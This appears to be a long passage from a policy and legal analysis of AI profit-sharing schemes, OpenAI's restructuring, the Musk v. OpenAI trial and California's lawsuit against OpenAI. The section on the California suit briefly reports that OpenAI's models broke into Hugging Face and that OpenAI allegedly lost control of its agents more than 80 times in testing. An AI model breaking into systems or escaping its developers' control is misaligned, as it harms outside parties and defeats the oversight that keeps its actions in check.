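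The example leaves out the warrant, assumes that the stake stays at 26%, and uses a much higher total for the caps than OpenAI may have had. Mowshowitz cites the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps added up to about $272 billion. With that total, the nonprofit would receive the same amount under the caps as from its stake if OpenAI were worth $368 billion, which is less than it was worth when it made the exchange. New investment would have raised the total, however. If the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 had come with a cap of five times the investment, investors would have been entitled to another $610 billion before the nonprofit received anything, and the two amounts would have been equal at about $1.2 trillion.

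Mowshowitz estimates that the nonprofit lost at least $250 billion and perhaps more than $500 billion. The loss depends on how likely extreme success was, which nobody can measure. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* uses the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions to calculate that OpenAI could be worth $30.9 trillion. Mowshowitz himself calls this calculation "deeply silly", but even a small chance of such a result would have been worth a great deal. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has disclosed neither the details of the caps nor the full terms of the warrant, so outsiders can't check whether the exchange was fair.

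The best argument for the stake is that it can pay sooner. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have been paid last and might have waited decades, whereas the foundation can sell shares when it finds buyers. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* announced that the foundation would make an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to technical work on AI resilience. But the foundation's grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, according to Slashdot, and if it spent the $1 billion it pledged for 2026 every year, it would take 25 years to meet the commitment.

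### The warrant

The foundation's warrant gives it additional shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the number of shares increases with the price. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* cites a report that the shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a $5 trillion valuation. EconoTimes reports that the foundation valued its rights to OpenAI shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025.

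A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year, and OpenAI is well ahead of that. SmartAsset put its valuation at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, up from about $500 billion at the restructuring. Part of the increase came from new investors' money, but the share price has roughly doubled. The price would now have to grow by about 12% a year to complete the tenfold rise on time.

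Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant's price target gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution, and that this could bias its safety committee. The danger is real but depends on how long the delay lasts. OpenAI says the price is measured at the end of the 15 years, so holding back one model for a few months would cost the foundation very little. A halt of several years, or a permanent decision not to sell an AGI, could make the warrant worthless.

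The warrant also gives the foundation a reason to favor gambles. Suppose the directors can choose either a certain tenfold rise in the share price or a coin toss that leads to a twentyfold rise or bankruptcy. The foundation's ordinary shares are worth the same on average either way, but the warrant pays only if the coin toss succeeds. The old caps had the same flaw. In the illustrative example, a certain payout of $1 trillion would give the nonprofit nothing, while an even chance of $2 trillion or nothing would give it $0.5 trillion on average. If the aim is to keep the foundation's finances from influencing its safety decisions, an ordinary stake is better than the warrant or the caps.

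### The Windfall Clause

AI developers can also commit to sharing profits before they earn them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a binding commitment to donate part of any profits too large to earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The amount would depend on the company's annual profit relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

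| Profit as a share of gross world product | Part of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. The rates apply band by band, as in an income tax, so the company always keeps more by earning more.

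The windfall clause would have been cheap to sign in 2019. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that a company with a 1% chance of windfall profits faced an expected cost of about $650 million in present money, though their assumptions seem to give something closer to $1 billion. Directors could have defended either figure as ordinary corporate giving, since courts judge a donation by what the directors knew when they agreed to it. Signing would be harder to defend now, because investors have bought shares expecting a windfall. No leading developer appears to have signed such a clause.

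O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall than a windfall clause. But a clause needs only a company's agreement, and it can send money to people in other countries, which legislators rarely do with taxes. Seger and colleagues describe the clause as a middle way and report a concern that taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories earn monopoly profits.

Enforcement is a harder problem. When a company promises money to humanity, it owes the money to no specific person or group, so the contract has to name a body that can inspect the company's accounts and sue. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company might exploit loopholes or refuse to pay, and that good drafting would solve only part of this problem.

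A company could also shift its profits by licensing its AGI cheaply to an affiliate that had not signed the clause, much as multinationals now shift profits by moving patents to low-tax countries. The clause could cover the whole group's profits, but not those of an unrelated company that bought the technology or hired the staff.

Even an honest company might pay late. Amazon reinvested so much that it reported little profit for most of its first twenty years, and an AGI developer could do the same by building data centres. With gross world product at roughly $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to EconoTimes, so it would owe nothing even if it had no costs. Under a clause based on revenue or share value, companies would pay sooner, but they might also have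 to pay while losing money.

### What Alaska and Norway pay

Governments have more experience sharing income from oil. Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Since 1982, the state has paid residents a yearly dividend, with each recipient getting the same amount. It was $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part-time.

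Norway's much larger fund, worth about $2 trillion, pays for public services instead of sending people cheques. The government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, which is its expected return after inflation. That is around $60 billion, or more than $10,000 for each Norwegian.

Both governments could fund these schemes because they controlled who could drill. Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and owns part of many fields directly. No government starts with a similar claim on AI, so advocates need another basis for one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, Senator Bernie Sanders argues that developers built AI on humanity's collective knowledge. Seger and colleagues similarly describe profit-sharing as compensation for the centuries of human work behind training data. That is a good reason to pay the public something, but it doesn't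 determine how much, and the people who wrote the data live all over the world.

Norway's fund invests only abroad, which stops Norwegians' savings from falling with their own economy. An equivalent fund for AI would sell its AI shares and buy other assets, which would make its income steadier. But a worker whose job is at risk from AI has a good reason to want the fund to keep those shares. They should rise in value in the same future in which wages fall, which makes them a kind of insurance for that worker.

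### Taxes that companies pay in shares

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed that each year large American companies give a public fund shares worth 2.5% of their value, and private landowners pay it 2.5% of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to every adult. Altman estimated that after a decade each adult would receive about $13,500 a year.

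Paying in shares solves some of the Windfall Clause's problems. A company can't avoid the tax by hiding its profits, and it needs no cash to pay. The public also benefits before the profits arrive, because share prices reflect expected earnings. Ownership would change gradually. If existing shareholders bought nothing back, their stake would shrink by 2.5% a year, and they would hold about half of the company after 27 years.

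Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) describes Sanders' bill, which would levy a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Sanders expects this to create a fund of nearly $7 trillion. The fund would distribute 5% a year, more than $1,000 for every American, and spend further gains on public services. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares to block decisions that hurt Americans. At Anthropic, the founders could still outvote the commission unless the law overrode their special share.

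Raising the cash for the payments would also be difficult. At five per cent of $7 trillion, they would total $350 billion a year, but young AI companies seldom pay dividends, and Anthropic doesn't plan to. The fund would have to sell shares to make up the difference. If it had to raise the whole amount that way, it would sell more than four times as much stock each year as Anthropic did in the largest public offering on record. Sales on that scale would lower the price of the shares it kept.

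Sanders says that the public can't lose money even if AI shares crash. This is true of the fund, which would pay nothing for its shares, but many Americans already own these companies through their pensions and would lose half of what they hold. Shareholders would probably challenge the transfer in court as a seizure of property without compensation. Companies could try to stay below the sales threshold or move abroad, so the tax would work better if it applied to everyone who sells AI in the United States, wherever they are based.

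### The stakes that companies have offered

Developers have themselves offered smaller stakes. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. In June, Chen's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (2026) described negotiations over OpenAI shares. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that the company had offered 5%, though the talks were still at an early stage.

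On 18 October Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund, which would begin with 5% of its shares if stockholders approved. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) adds that the board may commit another 2% for "every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline". Each step could mean a rise of 50% from the previous step or a rise equal to half the original baseline. If Anthropic's value reached ten times the baseline and the board committed 2% at each step, the fund would reach 15% under the first reading (five steps) and 41% under the second (eighteen steps). The board could also decide to add nothing.

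The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so it can pay individuals directly, which an ordinary charity mostly can't. Experts in the Associated Press' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* point out that this form also involves less disclosure than a private foundation and, unlike one, has no minimum for yearly spending. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, saw the announcement as a statement of intent to act later. That seems fair, because Anthropic had not yet said who would choose the recipients.

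Elon Musk responded that Anthropic should give its shares directly to the public, and promised one SpaceX share to every child in America in 2027. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) values Musk's pledge at about $10.7 billion, or $146 per child. Direct gifts avoid the question of who controls the fund, but families who need money will sell early and miss any later gains.

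The table compares these plans by assuming that each fund pays out 5% of its value every year in equal amounts. It uses populations of 340 million for the United States and 8.2 billion for the world. Only the Sanders bill provides for payments of this kind.

| Fund | Value | Yearly payment per American | Yearly payment if shared worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at its November 2026 valuation | $63 billion | $9 | $0.38 |
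| 5% of Anthropic at the offer price | $75 billion | $11 | $0.46 |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares, at about 22% of the company | $274 billion | $40 | $1.67 |
| Sanders's proposed fund | $7 trillion | $1,030 | $43 |

A 5% stake in one developer is far too small to replace anybody's wages, even when the company is worth more than $1 trillion. It could matter if AGI multiplied the company's value by ten or more, or if the fund paid only people who had lost their jobs.

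A public stake may also make the government a worse regulator. The Decoder warns that a government with shares in AI companies would have a reason to rescue them with taxpayers' money, and that a close tie would help shield OpenAI from future regulation. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation. Norway shows that a government can own part of an industry and still tax it heavily. Strict safety regulation is less certain, because a regulator who halted a profitable model would cut a payment that voters had come to expect. A fund that held shares in many industries and had no contact with the safety regulator would reduce the problem.

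Canada has different aims. The government will invest up to C$1.6 billion in the Toronto developer Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*, and the company will report on jobs and investment in Canada. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the deal brings "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". Unlike the recipients of a share tax, Canadians are paying for these shares and can lose money.

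### Computing power instead of money

In a 2024 podcast, Altman suggested giving everyone a share of the computing power that runs an advanced model. People could use their share, sell it or donate it, for example to cancer research. He called the idea "universal basic compute".

A grant like this gives people a right to use the system, while a dividend gives them only money. If AGI can do most work, an hour of use might be worth more each year, and a small business or a school could use it directly. Researchers who can't afford commercial prices benefit most. Anthropic already offers discounts to nonprofits and scientific institutions.

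Most individuals would probably do better with cash than with a grant of computing power. If they can sell the computing power, the grant is only a complicated way to pay them, and if they can't, much of it will go to waste. The developer would also still decide which uses to allow, so the grant could resemble the tokens that mining companies once paid their workers, which could be spent only at the company's shop.

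The amounts are also small for now. If a twentieth of the computing capacity that Anthropic rents from SpaceX for $15 billion a year were divided equally among Americans, each would get about $2 worth a year.

### Sharing with people in other countries

Nearly all of these schemes pay the citizens of one country, although people everywhere may lose jobs to AGI. A call-centre worker in Manila would get nothing from Sanders's fund. The OpenAI Foundation's purpose is to benefit all of humanity, but nobody outside the foundation is entitled to a particular payment.

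Equal payments to everyone in the world would be small, as the table shows, but payments to only the poorest would be large relative to their incomes. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. If they alone received the $350 billion a year that Sanders wants to distribute, each would get about $440, which is 40% of a $3-a-day income, and money buys more in poor countries. The strongest argument for international sharing is that a dollar does far more good there than in a rich country. The difficulty is that American voters would have to approve a tax whose proceeds went abroad.

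Countries agreed to a similar arrangement in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must share part of their value with other countries. It pays nothing for the first five years, then 1% of that value in the sixth year, rising by one percentage point a year to 7%. The rule was easy to accept because hardly anybody could reach those resources when the text was finished in 1982. Very little money, if any, has been paid under it. The United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, never joined the convention.

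A treaty on AGI income could copy the delayed start and gradual rise in payments, but governments would have to sign before they knew which of them would be paying, which is much harder in 2026 than it would have been in 2019. Developers can act sooner, through a Windfall Clause or by giving shares to an international fund, and poorer countries may prefer that to waiting for a treaty. Those countries should still ask for the shares themselves, because a developer can change the plans of a fund it owns.

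### Whether money can replace a say

The best argument for giving people a share of the income from AGI instead of a vote on how it is run is that a vote would be worth very little to the person who held it. One vote in eight billion could never change a developer's decision, but an equal share of a very large income might pay for a child's schooling. Most people with pensions already accept this arrangement and let fund managers vote on their behalf. Payments would also reach people who have no time for assemblies, and would leave technical decisions to those who understand them.

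The argument works well for commercial decisions such as prices and products, but it fails for decisions about catastrophic risk. The dead cannot be compensated, and money is poor compensation for living under a government that has used AGI to make itself impossible to remove. People who bear those risks need a way to stop a decision before it causes harm.

A right to income is also only as secure as its holder's power to defend it. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the dividend depends on a yearly budget decision. Alaskans could vote against their governor, but recipients of AGI income in other countries would have no such vote. If AGI did most of the work, people everywhere would also lose the power to strike, so they might be least able to defend the payments when they most depended on them.

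OpenAI's caps on investor returns show that even formal control may not be enough to protect a claim to AGI income. The nonprofit controlled the company and had the right to everything above the caps, but its board agreed to exchange that right for new terms, unanimously according to OpenAI. The people for whom the board held the right had no vote on the exchange.

People who receive a share of the income from AGI could vote on those payments without voting on other decisions about AGI. In 1999 Alaska's leaders held a nonbinding referendum on whether the state could spend some of the Permanent Fund's earnings on public services. About 83% of voters said no, and the state kept using its usual formula for the fund's dividend to residents until 2016, when the governor cut the dividend without another referendum.

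## Making an arrangement hold

Alaska's governor could cut the dividend because residents had no right to it that a court would enforce. A right over AGI can fail in the same way. To enforce one, its holder must find out about a breach, have legal permission to sue ("standing"), pay for the case, and reach a judge in time to prevent the harm. Most of the people AGI will affect don't have standing.

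### Seven kinds of promise

| Promise | Who can sue over it | Who can change it | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Usually nobody, though an attorney general can sue if it misled the public | The company | The same day |
| Company charter or statement of principles | The same, unless a binding document incorporates it | The company's leaders | The same day |
| Certificate of incorporation | Shareholders, within limits, and the attorney general if the organisation is a charity | The board and the shareholders together, plus any class of share with a veto | Days if a few people hold the votes, months in most listed companies |
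| Contract | The parties, and outsiders only if the contract gives them that right | The parties | As soon as they agree, often in private |
| Trust | The trustees, anyone its terms name, and the attorney general if it is charitable | Whoever its terms name, or a court | Depends on its terms |
| Agreement with an attorney general | The attorney general | Both sides, in writing | Weeks or months, and a new attorney general may be more willing |
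| Statute | The officials or people it names | The legislature | Usually months or years |

Legislatures can change even the statutes that a company relies on. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) required a public benefit corporation to get two thirds of its shareholders' votes before giving up that status. Delaware repealed the requirement in 2020. An ordinary majority is now enough unless the company's certificate of incorporation sets a higher threshold, so anyone who depends on a statutory threshold should copy it into the certificate.

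Courts are slow compared with AI developers. Elon Musk asked a federal judge in November 2024 to block OpenAI's restructuring while his lawsuit continued, and the judge took until March 2025 to refuse. California's attorney general investigated OpenAI for a year and a half before the 2025 settlement, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A judge can issue an emergency order within days, but only if somebody with standing knows what is about to happen and has evidence ready.

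### Who can sue a charity

The people a charity serves usually can't sue it, which protects it from lawsuits by everyone who dislikes how it spends its money. But if the attorney general is short of staff or reluctant to act, nobody enforces the charity's purpose.

Donors traditionally couldn't sue either, but California has relaxed that rule. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a ruling by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Musk's case, describes the change. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then let trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest" sue too. In 2005 an appeals court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over a professorship in heart and chest surgery, which the donor had funded but the university had not filled with a qualified person. Gonzalez Rogers relied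 on these cases when she held that Musk could sue as a donor, even though much of his money had reached OpenAI through intermediaries.

Her ruling doesn't bind California's state courts, and other states may still follow the older rule. It also helps only donors who gave for a specific purpose. Someone who lost a job to an OpenAI model has no case under charity law, and neither does any other member of the public, even though OpenAI exists to benefit "all of humanity."

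### Suing a public benefit corporation

Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law makes it very easy for PBC directors to satisfy their balancing duty. According to Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people affected by the company's conduct or to those the public benefit is meant to help. They satisfy their duty to shareholders if a decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that read a worrying safety report, discussed it and released the AGI anyway would probably meet this standard.

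Under section 367, shareholders of an unlisted company can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests only if they together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% is worth $25 billion, so hardly anyone except the foundation, Microsoft and a few other large investors could sue. Anthropic's investors faced a similar barrier, about $19 billion at its May valuation, until the company listed its shares in November. In a listed company worth over $100 million, shares worth $2 million are enough, so 200 people with $10,000 each can now meet the threshold.

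A listing therefore makes it much easier to bring a case, and a campaign group could buy enough shares to do so. It would have to buy them in advance, because shareholders who sue on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the directors made the decision. The group couldn't avoid the threshold by suing in its own name. Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied the threshold to suits on the company's behalf, but the current section covers every kind of action. Investors could also use section 367 to argue that directors had given the public too much weight, but they would probably lose as well under such a lenient test.

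### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit came closer than any other to a ruling on whether OpenAI had kept its founding promises. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and filed the federal case that August. He had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and argued that the money created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use it as agreed, to develop AI for the public's benefit. He claimed that OpenAI broke the trust by becoming a profit-making business, and that Microsoft helped.

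His best evidence dated from 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to raise more money. In September Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless it firmly committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Greg Brockman, another founder, gave similar assurances. That November, after a meeting with Musk, Brockman wrote in his private notes: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A "b-corp" is a for-profit company with a social purpose.

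OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019 and moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into it. OpenAI had sent Musk drafts of the term sheet and announcement, and he didn't reply to either. But Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the details of the investors' profit caps.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations came with no such commitment, that a nonprofit still ran the company, and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company if he could control it. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, saw no problem with the for-profit arm and testified that it had created about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit.

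The emails and notes are strong evidence that Altman and Brockman let Musk believe something they doubted themselves. They are weaker evidence of a trust, because only about a quarter of the money Musk donated came after he left the board in February 2018. He would have had to show that the earlier donations carried the same condition. When Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring, she had treated the existence of a trust as the central question and wrote that if there was one, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs" (Fortune, 2025).

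Musk dropped his fraud claims on the eve of the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Musk wanted more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the restructuring undone (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

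The trial began on 27 April 2026 and included 11 days of live testimony. On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, after about 90 minutes, that Musk had sued too late. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives cut-off dates of August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021 for the three claims, so Musk couldn't rely on harm he had suffered before those dates. The jury found that he knew of OpenAI's conduct as early as 2021. His public complaint in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" supported that finding.

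The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion, but she adopted its finding and said there was substantial evidence for it. Because the claims were late, neither she nor the jury decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Microsoft had helped. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jurors also didn't reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved too badly to deserve a remedy. The verdict therefore doesn't mean that a court approved OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, or that another developer may copy it.

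Musk said he would appeal, but a party can normally appeal only after the court has decided every claim in the case, and his antitrust claims are still open. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By August Gonzalez Rogers had not entered one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese. He appears not to have appealed since. In July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator, who is trying to settle the whole dispute, including OpenAI's claims against Musk. If Musk does appeal, the higher court will review her decision, not the jury's. A law professor told Bloomberg Law that the jury's verdict technically has "no standing" there (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026).

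The case exposes two problems with leaving enforcement to donors. The first is that few people could afford such a case, and Musk, who could, owned a competing developer. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and even a donor with a good case would struggle to dispel that suspicion. The second is that someone who has enough information to suspect a breach usually has to investigate and sue before the deadline, even if important terms are still secret. A company can therefore announce a change in outline, keep the details private and wait for the deadline to pass. California's attorney general generally has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so a claim over the 2019 transfer might remain possible until 2029. But the attorney general agreed not to oppose the 2025 restructuring, which would make such a claim awkward to bring.

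### California's investigation becomes a lawsuit

California has continued to investigate OpenAI since the settlement. On 22 July 2026, Bracy and Orson Aguilar reported that the attorney general's office had confirmed an "ongoing investigation" in reply to a public records request. OpenAI had disclosed only the day before that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so that investigation probably began over something else. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, later opened an investigation into the hack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September.

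On 16 November the California Attorney General sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that its safeguards were adequate. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. He wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he describes, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

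OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta based the case on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to any business. He didn't need to prove that OpenAI had violated its charitable purpose or the 2025 settlement. Public statements that nobody could enforce as promises are now evidence that OpenAI misled people. A blog post therefore has some legal effect, though a company could respond by promising less.

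The case is also good evidence that a state can act against a company it depends on. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the hack. That is quick for a government but much slower than the attack, which lasted about two and a half days.

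The settlement gave the attorney general regular meetings with OpenAI's executives, yet he still needed subpoenas, and he says the subpoenas didn't get him the facts. Such an agreement would work better if it required the company to report each loss of control within days, in a set form, and included a penalty for leaving anything out.

### How arrangements come undone

OpenAI's investors got the company to change its structure by making their money conditional on the change. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion, reportedly with the right to ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank's later investment put another $10 billion at risk if the restructuring failed. Together, these sums were more than three times OpenAI's 2024 loss of about $5 billion. The nonprofit's board could still legally refuse to restructure, but refusing had become extremely expensive.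 After the board promised in May 2025 to keep control, SoftBank's finance chief said that from its perspective "nothing has really changed".

OpenAI's lawyers told California that many potential investors had declined because of the old structure, so the company may have had little choice but to accept investors' conditions. But it accepted them before the attorneys general had decided whether it could restructure. The 2025 settlement has the same weakness. The foundation must notify California before it consents to a change of control, but it doesn't have to when the company accepts money on terms that make such a change hard to refuse. A regulator should see those terms before the company signs.

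Staff can undo an arrangement by leaving, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in November 2023 while a share sale was pending. Some apparently joined the threat because they thought the company would otherwise collapse. California law voids most non-compete agreements, so a developer can't simply forbid its staff to leave for a competitor. It could schedule share sales far in advance and guarantee that they will go ahead even if the board halts a system or replaces the chief executive. Employees would then lose less by accepting the board's decision.

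Directors with two loyalties may start dismantling an arrangement long before outsiders notice. In February 2022 Altman, who was both OpenAI's chief executive and a director of its nonprofit, shared restructuring plans with Microsoft. According to FindLaw, one aim was to remove the nonprofit from "formal control" and so reduce "private benefit risk", apparently the danger that a charity loses its privileges because it serves private interests. OpenAI published its plan to restructure almost three years later and said the main reason was its need for capital. Altman had said he held no equity in OpenAI, so a rule that barred only directors with a financial stake from voting on the restructuring might not have applied to him. A better rule would also bar the company's executives from voting on changes to their own oversight.

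Secret terms make all of this harder to detect. OpenAI never published the details of its profit caps, but Musk's lawsuit brought out Microsoft's terms:

| Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in 2019 | $20 billion | 20 |
| $2 billion in 2021 | $12 billion | 6 |
| $10 billion in 2023 | $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

OpenAI also testified that its for-profit arm's overall cap in 2019 was "north of $250 billion", an amount investors had to receive before the nonprofit got a share of the rest. Gonzalez Rogers set out these figures in 2026, after OpenAI had abolished the caps, so it was too late for anyone to object to the 20% annual rise.

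### When health insurers stopped being charities

American regulators had faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when many nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. The insurers had built their value with the help of tax exemptions and a charitable purpose, so regulators in several states insisted that the value go to new charitable foundations.

Blue Cross of California was the largest early case. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public for roughly $500 million. It then argued that it owed the public nothing, because the parent organisation was still a nonprofit. But the share sale implied that the whole business was worth about $2.5 billion. Under pressure from the state's regulator and legislators, Blue Cross eventually agreed to endow two foundations, the California HealthCare Foundation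 and the California Endowment, with cash and shares worth about $3.2 billion in 1996.

OpenAI's nonprofit likewise moved its business into a for-profit arm years before regulators reviewed the outcome. Its claim was much harder to price, because it consisted mainly of any profits above the caps. The only outside offer came in 2025, when a group of investors led by Musk bid $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. That October, the foundation received a stake worth more, about $130 billion, and kept control of the company's board. But Musk's bid is a poor benchmark, since a competitor might offer less than the assets were worth and still hope to win.

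The insurers' foundations gave up control in exchange for money. The California HealthCare Foundation had to sell its WellPoint shares over time, and both it and the California Endowment now fund health programmes but have no say over the company. That was reasonable for an insurer, because money can buy medical care elsewhere. It would be a poor exchange for a charity that might have to keep a dangerous AGI off the market, so California's attorney general was right to bargain for control as well as money in 2025.

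### Whether corporate structure makes a difference

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) examines whether the legal forms of leading AI companies affect what they do. Lévesque wrote the November report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power. It compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic. All three profess to benefit humanity. The report describes each company's structure and then examines its conduct. OpenAI's changes of legal form also make it possible to compare the same company over time.

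Lévesque concluded that the companies all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". They do this because training and running AI costs so much that each company must keep raising money, whatever purpose is written in its certificate. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

The explanation is plausible, and the history of OpenAI's investors supports it. But "any" is too strong, because Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms in 2026 at the risk of losing far more than one contract. A sceptic could reply that the refusal also helped its reputation with customers and staff. That is true, but by that standard almost any decision could count as financially motivated.

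Three companies are also too few to separate the effect of structure from that of their other differences. They all compete for the same researchers, chips and investors, and none has had enough money to ignore the market while it built frontier models, so the comparison can't show how a nonprofit or a trust would behave with secure funding. It also can't show what the companies would have done under weaker structures. Outsiders may never know if a board quietly delayed a model or turned down an investor. No developer has yet had to decide whether to withhold a system that everyone agrees is AGI.

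Lévesque ends with ways to enforce the companies' missions, the weakest part of the existing structures. Delaware's statute contains a few that developers could use immediately. By default, a PBC must report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to shareholders. Its certificate or bylaws can require it to report more often, publish the reports and obtain independent certification. The certificate can also provide that failing to balance the required interests counts as bad faith or disloyalty. Directors could then lose their usual protection from paying damages, which would give them a personal reason to take the public benefit seriously. That risk might also deter good candidates, so a company would have to define the failure narrowly.

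### A test for any arrangement

Anyone judging a promise about AGI can ask five questions.

1. Which binding document contains the promise, and can outsiders read it?
2. Who can enforce it, apart from the company and the people who profit from it?
3. Would that person hear of a breach early enough to stop it?
4. Who can change the promise, and would they gain from changing it?
5. If the holder used the right, could staff, investors or suppliers force a retreat?

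The OpenAI safety committee's power to halt a release does fairly well on enforcement and amendment, because the attorney general can go to court to enforce it and must agree to any change in the settlement. It does badly on the other questions, because the contract behind it is unpublished, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, and staff could still leave if the committee withheld a valuable system.

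Some signs of failure appear well before anyone breaks a promise outright:

- The company accepts money on condition that it changes the arrangement.
- Valuable assets move to a body that the promise doesn't cover, as they did at OpenAI in 2019 and at Blue Cross in 1993.
- The company describes the same right in weaker words, as when OpenAI's nonprofit went from governing AGI to having "access" to technology.
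- Overseers take jobs at the company, or sit on its board in such numbers that they would be overruling themselves.
- The overseers publish no record of what they asked for and what the company refused.
- A regulator has to subpoena information that the company had agreed to share.
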